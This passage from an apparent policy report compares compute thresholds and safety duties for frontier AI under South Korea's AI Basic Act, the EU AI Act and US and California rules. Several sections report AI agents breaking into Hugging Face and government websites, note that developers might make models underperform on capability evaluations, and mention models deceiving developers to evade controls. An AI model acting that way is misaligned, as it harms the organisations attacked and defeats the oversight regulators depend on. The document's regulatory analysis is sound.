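CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies based outside South Korea, also criticized the term "AI business operator" as too broad and inconsistently applied. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers who build systems from those of deployers who integrate them into services for end users. The reading that applies the safety duty only to developers gives the association most of what it wanted on that duty.

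Most developers that might cross the threshold are foreign, and Eichen notes that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI may affect users in South Korea. A foreign operator must appoint a representative in the country if it meets any of several criteria, such as annual revenue of at least one trillion won (about $680 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million users in South Korea in the last quarter of the previous year. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact, but appointing one doesn't give South Korean inspectors access to the company's computers or staff.

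### Orders, fines and the grace period

A developer that violates Article 32 faces a fine only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The ministry may investigate if it discovers or suspects a violation, or receives a complaint, and it may issue the order if it finds a violation. The fine is up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

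The maximum fine is trivial for a company that can train a model at this scale. If renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, the fine is about 0.03% of that. It may also be less than the company would have spent on the assessment it skipped. The order to stop is the more serious threat, because losing access to South Korean customers could cost a large developer far more than the fine. But the ministry might hesitate to cut off a service that many South Korean businesses rely on, and the fine does little to help it if a foreign company refuses to obey.

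Even these sanctions are largely on hold for the first year, though accounts of the grace period differ. The Korea Herald, reporting on a ministry briefing two days before the Act took effect, said there would be no investigations or administrative sanctions for at least a year. Park, who cites a ministry press release from the next day, says investigations will still take place in serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights abuses. Eichen describes only a delay in fines and warns companies that the ministry can issue corrective orders in the meantime.

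These accounts mix what the ministry may do with what it plans to do. The Act gave it the power to investigate and issue orders from 22 January 2026, and the grace period is its policy on using that power. Park's account is probably the closest to the policy, because it relies on the ministry's own later statement and explains the exception. A developer could expect an investigation and perhaps an order if its model contributed to a death, but probably advice if it had merely failed to submit its documentation.

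The grace period will end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Officials said they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions.

### The statement that no model qualified

At the same briefing, the government said it believed no existing AI model, in South Korea or abroad, met the criteria for the safety duty. The Korea Herald's report gives no reasons for individual models. Park agrees that no South Korean model had reached 10^26 operations, but for American models he cites Epoch AI projections that put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26.

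Park calls these projections speculative, and the ministry may simply have refused to rely on them. But for both models to fall below the threshold, the Grok 4 figure would have to be more than five times too high and the GPT-4.5 figure almost four times too high. A large company could also plausibly perform 10^26 operations. If a cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 290 days, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 29.

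If the ministry accepted that some models had crossed the compute threshold, it must have thought they failed one of the other conditions. GPT-4.5 might have failed the state-of-the-art condition, since OpenAI had released newer models by January 2026. But some models are always state of the art, so this explanation works only if all of those took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is possible, because newer models don't always take more compute to train than older ones.

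The risk condition is the most convenient explanation and the hardest to check. The ministry could say that nobody had shown that existing models could seriously affect many people's lives, safety or rights. However, the condition concerns possible harm, and a regulator that waited for proof would lose much of the benefit of a duty to assess risk in advance.

Events since January have made such an answer harder to defend. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to 김's article, the Australian government said OpenAI had notified it in September that AI agents had broken into government websites. These incidents don't show that a model endangers life on a large scale, but they make it harder to dismiss the possibility of broad harm without an explanation, especially since hospitals and power companies also depend on networked computers.

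The later accounts by DLA Piper, MLex and 김 give no sign that the government has changed its view. 김 describes the safety duty as current law but names no model that meets the conditions. Without published reasons, a developer cannot tell whether the ministry thought its model used too little compute, relied on technology that was too old or posed too limited a risk, and its next model might differ on any of these points. A company that sees no reason to disagree with the ministry will not submit documentation that might show the ministry to be wrong.

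### The South Korean debate

In April 2025, Jeonga Hwang, a National Assembly member and former scientist, introduced a bill to postpone enforcement of the Act for three years. The bill did not win enough support in committee, and the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a delay. Ten days before the Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for starting a public debate on amendments when enforcement began.

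Start-ups complained about the burden of the Act and said they were unprepared for it. Large South Korean platforms such as Naver and Kakao welcomed its support for the industry but worried about its rules. Little of this concerns Article 32. A start-up that cannot spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run will not come near 10^26 operations, and it has more reason to worry about the rules on high-impact and generative AI.

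The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had more at stake in the safety duty. In October 2025 it asked the government not to require outside certification, to simplify reporting, to clarify the ministry's investigative powers and to divide responsibility clearly between developers and deployers. The government does not seem to have conceded much on reporting, since the incident deadlines are short, although the grace period softens them.

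Other critics object to the threshold itself. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue that compute thresholds and similar procedural rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable. They are right that crossing 10^26 operations does not show how carefully a company behaves. But the duties that follow can produce useful information, such as a report of an incident that the ministry would otherwise learn about from the press. Their criticism is stronger against quarterly updates on risks that have not changed.

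Newer systems can improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them, for example by working through a problem in many steps. Park objects instead that a threshold based on training compute misses this gain in capability, and he therefore thinks the figure of 10^26 needs reconsidering. He does not propose another number. Lowering the threshold would not fully address his objection, because a developer can increase inference compute after training without changing the model. Park also finds the safety guideline too broad and vague for developers to know what they must do.

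Civil society groups criticised the government for doing too little to protect citizens. In September 2025, four organisations, including the lawyers' group Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, called for genuine public consultation to protect citizens affected by AI. The day after the Act took effect, they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. South Korea's National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had urged caution about postponing the rules and asked for the decree to better protect human dignity.

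Much of this dispute is about people who are affected by an AI system but never use it. The Act requires companies to protect "users", and under the ministry's reading the user of a hiring program is the employer, not the job applicant. The safety duty for very large systems also covers risks to the lives, safety and basic rights of people who are not users, but it protects no one as long as no system meets the conditions.

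The ministry told industry that the law is a modest framework with room to adjust. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, said at the January briefing that the aim was to let people use AI with trust, not to stop its development. He promised to work with smaller companies on their problems. He told those who thought the Act unfinished that it had passed because the country "needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". This is a reasonable defence of a first law on a new subject, but it doesn't explain why the government wrote a safety duty it thought applied to nobody.

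Officials also called the legal safety duty for the most advanced AI a world first. That claim is hard to accept because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months.

The ministry has since formed a task force to amend the Act. The presidential council on AI strategy has asked it to protect affected people, not only users, and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. The council's requests, as Park lists them, do not cover the compute threshold or the two conditions that the decree added.

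A problem with the definition of a developer may matter more. At a November 2026 seminar reported in 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that the Act regulates companies that "provide" AI. A bank that assesses loans with a system it built itself might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties. She asked for a clearer definition to rule out this reading, without claiming that it was correct.

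Kang was speaking about high-impact AI, but the same definition applies to the safety duty. A company that trained a model with 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research might argue that it had not provided the model to anyone. Its engineers could then run the model for months, and the ministry would have no clear basis for demanding a risk assessment until the company offered the model to customers.

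## The European Union: a compute presumption backed by designation

The EU's AI Act gives training compute a smaller legal role than South Korea's decree does. In South Korea, the developer of a system trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has no safety duty for it, whatever the system can do. In the EU, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and compute is evidence of them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. Below that figure, the European Commission can still designate individual models as carrying systemic risk.

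### The legal test

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the test as it stood in the version of 27 July 2026. A model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, as measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute figure of 10^25 appears only in the article's second paragraph, where it creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

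The European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. (A recital is one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles.) The standard therefore rises as the technology improves, and a model that led the field in 2024 may fall well short of it by the end of 2026. "Match" is also vague. A model might equal the leaders at programming but trail them at everything else, and neither the article nor the recital settles whether that is enough.

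On a literal reading, a model could meet Article 51's test without reaching the compute threshold. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations that performed as well as the best models would count as having systemic risk without any decision by the Commission, and its developer would have to report it. But the Act names no benchmark or score that the developer could use to check whether its model qualifies. Compute is the only part of the test that a company can calculate for itself, so most cases will probably depend on the presumption.

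The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in the July 2026 version of the Act, appears not to have changed Articles 51 and 52. The Commission labels amended passages in its online text, and neither article has a label. The last two paragraphs of Article 52 also match the older wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses and banned AI systems that generate certain sexual content. It mentions no change to Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk.

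### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the test or the developer learns that it will. Because a developer may learn this in advance, the deadline can fall during training, or even before it.

The cluster of 10,000 chips performs about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If a company decides on 1 March to do that run and starts the same day, it must notify the Commission by 15 March. The run passes 10^25 operations around 30 March, and the model is finished at the end of May. If developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will reach the threshold, as Erben and colleagues think, some notifications will be due before training starts.

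Article 52 does not define when a developer planning a training run knows that its model will meet the test. Companies change budgets and abandon runs, so a cautious developer might notify the Commission of a model it never trains, while another might call its plan provisional until the run is well under way. The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the test, which for most developers will be an estimate of compute under the Commission's counting rules. If the Commission learns of an unreported systemic-risk model, it may designate the model on its own initiative, and the developer could also be fined for failing to notify.

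A developer may contest the classification by sending its arguments with the notification. It must show that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its "specific characteristics", does not present systemic risks. The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

A company would probably find it much easier to show that its model is weak than to show that a model as capable as the leading ones is harmless. It might, for example, spend 1.2 × 10^25 operations on inefficient training and end up with a model far weaker than the leading ones. Article 52 refers here to systemic risks, not capabilities, but recital 111 attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", so evidence of weak capabilities should count. A promise to monitor customers would probably not help, because it describes the company's conduct, not the model's characteristics.

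The timing makes either argument difficult. A company that notifies the Commission in mid-March about a model it will finish in May has no finished model to test. It can use scaling laws to extrapolate from smaller training runs, but these are poor at predicting a particular ability, such as finding weaknesses in software. Article 52 does not provide for a second attempt once the company has test results.

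If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model counts as one with systemic risk. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime, so a company that waited for the answer before starting its safety work would be taking a legal risk. After a rejection, the company could challenge the decision in the EU courts. However, a developer can ask for a reassessment after six months only if the Commission designated its model based on the Annex XIII criteria. On the wording alone, a developer whose arguments failed has no such right, even if its model has since become ordinary.

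### Designation

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. At the end of July 2026, the Commission wrote that the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, so for most of the first year only the Commission could have started a designation.

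The Commission could begin with published test results and then demand documents from the developer to decide whether a model below 10^25 operations should be designated. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can evaluate the model itself if these are not enough or if the panel has issued an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for the evaluations. The European Commission can demand access to the model's parameters and source code and to the computers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the evaluators asked and train the model to answer them well. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, but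 must take into account any business relationship they had with a developer in the previous 12 months.

Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer has the same duties as if the model's training had crossed the threshold, and Article 52 gives it no period to prepare. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, for example, the developer could apply on 1 September at the earliest. It could argue that newer models had far overtaken its own or that most of its customers had left, but not merely that the original decision was wrong. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the developer could not ask again until June 2028.

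Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026 there was no sign of such a list, and the Commission had not announced the designation of any model, above or below the threshold. No accepted objection has come to light either, but the Commission may have accepted one without announcing it, because Article 52 does not require an announcement.

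The missing list matters most to companies that build products on these models. A software firm choosing between two models for its hiring program cannot look up which developer has to test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. It has to rely on the developer's own statements or on outside estimates of training compute.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must base a designation on an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria, and a Commission Q&A gives another, the results of capability evaluations. Some of these examples concern what a model can do, while others concern how many people and businesses it could affect.

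| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | Capability |
| Quality or size of the training data | Capability, indirectly |
| Input and output modalities, such as text, images or sound | Capability |
| Level of autonomy | Capability |
| Tools the model has access to | Mostly capability |
| Scalability | Capability and exposure |
| Number of business users | Exposure |
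| Number of end users | Exposure |

Capability evaluations are the most direct evidence, but a developer that wants to avoid designation has a reason to make its model do worse on them. The size of the training data is hard to disguise from an inspector, but it is easy to misread because, on data alone, a tiny model can look like a more serious case than a far larger one. The 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost 700 times as many parameters.

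Modalities show what kinds of task a model can perform. One that can read images as well as text might interpret a photograph of laboratory equipment, for instance. Autonomy is how much a model can do without a person directing each step, and it matters more when the model has tools. With internet access and a command line, a model might carry out an attack on a computer network that it could otherwise only describe. The developer does not always choose the tools. A software firm may connect a model to a bank's email system without telling the company that trained it.

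Recital 111 does not explain "scalability". It could mean how easily someone can run many copies of a model at once, which increases what the copies can achieve together and how many people they affect. More than 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A test of a single copy might not have revealed that danger.

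Counting business users and counting end users measure exposure differently. A bank with two million customers is one business user, and so is a florist. Counting end users would show the difference, but the developer might not know the bank's figures. With an open model, the developer may know only how often people downloaded it, and one download can supply a whole company or sit unused on a student's laptop. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), published by the Commission's research centre, examines how to measure reach. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The draft of November 2023 used the same number as an automatic trigger for the stricter duties, but in the final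 Act it is one criterion in the Commission's overall assessment.

It is uncertain whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 mentions a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach. Both texts, and the presumption at 10,000 business users, support designating a modestly capable model that thousands of companies have built into their products. A developer would answer that the same recital attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, and that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models. The word "or" in Article 51 gives the Commission the better argument, but a designation based on both capability and reach would be easier to defend in court.

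### Changing the threshold and the criteria

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a regulation that alters details of an EU law without reopening the whole law. Parliament and the Council can block it, normally within three months. South Korea's decree has no such check. The figure was still 10^25 in the July 2026 version of Article 51.

Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt a delegated act when one is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The Commission may then raise or lower the figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators. In its questions and answers, it also mentioned introducing further thresholds alongside the first. Under Article 52, it may specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, for example by setting a number of end users above which it would normally examine a model. To prepare for such decisions, the European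 Commission (2025) collected six expert reports on compute thresholds and ways to classify models.

Recital 111 gives two reasons to adjust the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and they can justify opposite changes. If a new method lets developers achieve with 4 × 10^24 operations what used to take 2 × 10^25, a fixed threshold would miss capable models, which is a reason to lower it. But there is a reason to raise it if chips become so cheap that hundreds of companies can afford 10^25 operations while the leaders use 50 times as much, because the presumption would then cover many models that are far from the most advanced.

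The Act's definition supports raising the threshold, because high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. The European Commission has also said that the threshold is meant to single out those models. The drawback, as with South Korea's state-of-the-art condition, is that a model doesn't become safer when its rivals improve. The Commission could partly make up for this by designating the more dangerous models that fell below the new threshold, but it would have to examine each one.

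### The duties of Article 55 and the Code of Practice

A developer whose model carries systemic risk has four duties on top of those for every general-purpose model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing
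- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them promptly
- protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity

The European Commission lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list covers both people misusing a model and a model acting against its developer's wishes.

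Article 55 leaves most details open, including how many tests are enough and what level of risk is acceptable. For these details, developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign.

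Meta still has to comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. If a company complies with a European standard, the Act presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers. Signing the Code does not create this presumption, but according to Christoph, the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

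Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for four tasks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company might give oversight to a board committee, ownership to the executives who run training and release, support and monitoring to a risk department, and assurance to internal auditors. People other than those who want to release a model would then also check that it is safe. The commitment also requires the company to give everyone assigned these tasks enough staff, money, information and computing power. Auditors, for example, need computing power to repeat safety tests.

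Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told ECO and other journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That goes beyond the wording of Article 55, which requires evaluation by up-to-date methods but does not say who must carry it out. The Commission could argue that outside testing has become part of the state of the art, and this would be easier to argue against a company that had promised such testing.

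### Fines and other measures

The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000.

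The Commission can fine a developer that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, failed to comply with a request for information, ignored a required measure or refused access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every ground, so a developer that withholds test results can be fined as much as one that breaks the rules in other ways.

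The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts that period, though the total cannot normally exceed ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

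A fine would come too late to stop a dangerous model, but the Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement. A developer might dispute whether procedural rules can create this power. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it order a model's restriction or withdrawal, and that the regulation only allows it to act sooner.

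### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over developers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 belong to this older group, although Epoch AI projects both at far above 10^25 operations.

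The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, who represents developers in their dealings with the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A legal commentary on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on 26 August (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

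Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety requests covered testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq.

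Mätzler writes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Despite the title, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request made under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. He adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have some idea of which models carry systemic risk, presumably from developers' notifications, although the Commission has not published a list.

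The Commission did not name the companies at first. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent those two companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the office still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

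Her last remark points to a weakness in the reporting duty. The Commission can fine a company for concealing an incident, but a company cannot report a break-in it has not noticed. It might notice more if it watched its agents more closely, and the Commission could treat poor monitoring as a failure to assess and reduce risks under Article 55. To do so, the Commission would need to know what the company could have seen at the time, which requires access to the company's records as well as its answers to questions.

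The AI Office is looking into closer supervision of this kind. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators would work inside a developer for an extended period, with much the same access as an employee to its internal models, staff and documents. The experts will discuss whether evaluators could see incident records and monitoring systems. The AI Office has not announced that it will require such evaluations.

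By 9 November, Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possible next step. That isn't unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose rules for very large platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, but its early proceedings led to no fines in the first year. He also notes that the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

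### Flexibility and uncertainty

A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but not whether the Commission will designate its model. The presumption at 10,000 business users gives it one fixed threshold, but only for reach, and recital 111 gives no scores or weights for the other criteria. If a start-up trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and three million people were using it a year later, its lawyers could not tell investors whether the company would soon need a safety team, outside testers and stronger protection against theft.

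Designation is hardest to predict for models with average abilities and many users. A company whose model rivals the leaders on public benchmarks can foresee that the Commission might examine it, and if the model really matches them, Article 51 arguably covers it already. The Commission could make the harder cases more predictable by publishing more figures in a delegated act. But companies could then stay just below each figure, as they can now by ending a training run at 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so making that tactic unreliable requires leaving some uncertainty.

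Slowness is the more serious problem. To designate a model, the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and write a decision that would survive a legal challenge. If this took six months, designation would still be useful for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, because the developer could test it, add safeguards and watch for misuse. For an open model, much of the benefit would be gone, because the developer could not recall the copies already in use.

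More staff would shorten the delay. Soares reports that the Commission has proposed 38 additional employees for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Commission could instead lower the threshold to, say, 10^24 operations, so that the presumption covered smaller models without the Commission having to designate each one. Developers would know before training whether the presumption would apply to them. But many would have to notify the Commission of fairly ordinary models, and officials would spend their time reading objections instead of examining the most capable models. Designation lets the Commission add a single dangerous model without placing duties on every company that used a similar amount of compute. South Korea's ministry cannot do this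 and would have to ask the Cabinet to change the decree for everyone.

On balance, the Commission's power to designate models is worth having, because no single compute threshold can separate an efficient, dangerous model from an inefficient, harmless one. So far the benefit is theoretical, because the Commission has announced no designations since the duties began to apply in August 2025. A developer below 10^25 operations therefore has little practical reason to prepare for one. The first published decision would help such developers plan, because they could compare their own models with the designated model and see which criteria counted most.

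## United States: compute thresholds combined with company revenue

The 10^26-operation figure in South Korea's decree comes from the United States, where President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order. No federal law bases developers' safety duties on training compute, but California put the figure into a statute in 2025. The statute also takes the developer's annual revenue into account, so its heaviest duties fall only on large companies.

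### Executive Order 14110 and the origin of 10^26

An executive order is a President's instruction to federal agencies, and a later President can revoke it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government, including on their measures to meet safety objectives. It defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

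A developer could not easily tell from that description whether it had to report, so the order also told Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until Commerce did so, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

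The 10^26 figure was therefore a stopgap. The cluster figure is a speed rather than a total, and matches about 100,000 chips of the H100 generation. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Owners had to report the location and computing power of their clusters so the government could learn who was able to train a very large model before anyone trained one.

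Biological sequence data represents DNA, proteins and similar molecules as strings of letters. The threshold for models trained primarily on such data was a thousand times lower than the general one, and the example cluster would reach it in about seven hours. The order did not define "primarily". It gave no reason for the lower figure, but it commissioned a study of how models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks. A language model trained on text that included biology textbooks came under the general threshold, even if it could provide more information about viruses than a small model trained on viral genomes.

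The order also did not explain why the general figure was 10^26. A later California bill used the same number. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had found models above it especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4 and Llama 3. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a successor would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to cross the threshold.

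President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which also singles out the most advanced models but identifies them by capability. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, a classified set of tests will measure how good models are at cyber operations and determine which ones are "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting oversight as voluntary, without formal licensing.

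As with any capability test, a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will be covered. Because these tests are classified, outsiders also cannot check whether the government applies them consistently.

### SB 1047: a second condition in dollars

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, would have required much more than reporting. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take that care and such harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages.

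Critics objected that falling chip prices would bring smaller and smaller companies over the threshold. Legislators responded by also requiring that the compute used to train the model cost at least $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's low rental rate, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet both conditions. If chip prices then halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26. The cost condition would in effect have raised the compute threshold each year without a new law.

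Like South Korea's state-of-the-art condition, it could have exempted later models that were just as dangerous. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### SB 53: frontier developers and large frontier developers

California enacted a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but uses the company's revenue instead of the model's cost as the other criterion (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

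A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those for later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues, from any source, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a frontier developer with no sales still counts as large if a corporation with $50 billion in revenue owns it.

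| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it yearly |
| Report on releasing a model | Basic facts such as intended uses, restrictions and languages | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Models used inside the company | No regular report | Summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months |
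| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same duty |
| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries about internal use. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The company chooses its own limits, and the state can penalise it for not keeping to them, so a company could write a weak framework and still comply with it. Publication discourages this to some extent, because customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

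A smaller frontier developer has far fewer duties. A California State Assembly committee called the report it must publish when releasing a model "high-level", and most companies already publish the required facts at launch. It must also report serious incidents, but the Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the attorney general would need another law to punish it for concealing one. Its employees, however, can sue over retaliation whatever the company's revenue.

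The incident duty is also narrow. It covers loss of control or theft of a model if someone is killed or injured, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which data was stolen but nobody was injured, would probably not qualify unless the agents had deceived their developer to get around its controls and materially increased a catastrophic risk. Under South Korea's guidance, however, an exposure of personal information can qualify.

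Classifying developers by the previous year's revenue creates a delay. Suppose a start-up earns $80 million in 2026, releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in August 2027 and earns $900 million that year. It becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, months after customers began using the model. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell may never become one. Revenue shows whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of the company's ability to build a dangerous model.

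Only the legislature can change these figures. The Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this annual review with the European Commission's power to amend its threshold by delegated act. The South Korean government can act even faster, and it amended its decree in two months.

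### New York, Illinois and the attempts to override state laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already begun registering the companies it covers. Like SB 53, it requires them to publish a safety policy and reports on their models. According to 김, they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days from discovery. If New York's period also runs from discovery, a company operating in both states would probably send both reports together within 72 hours.

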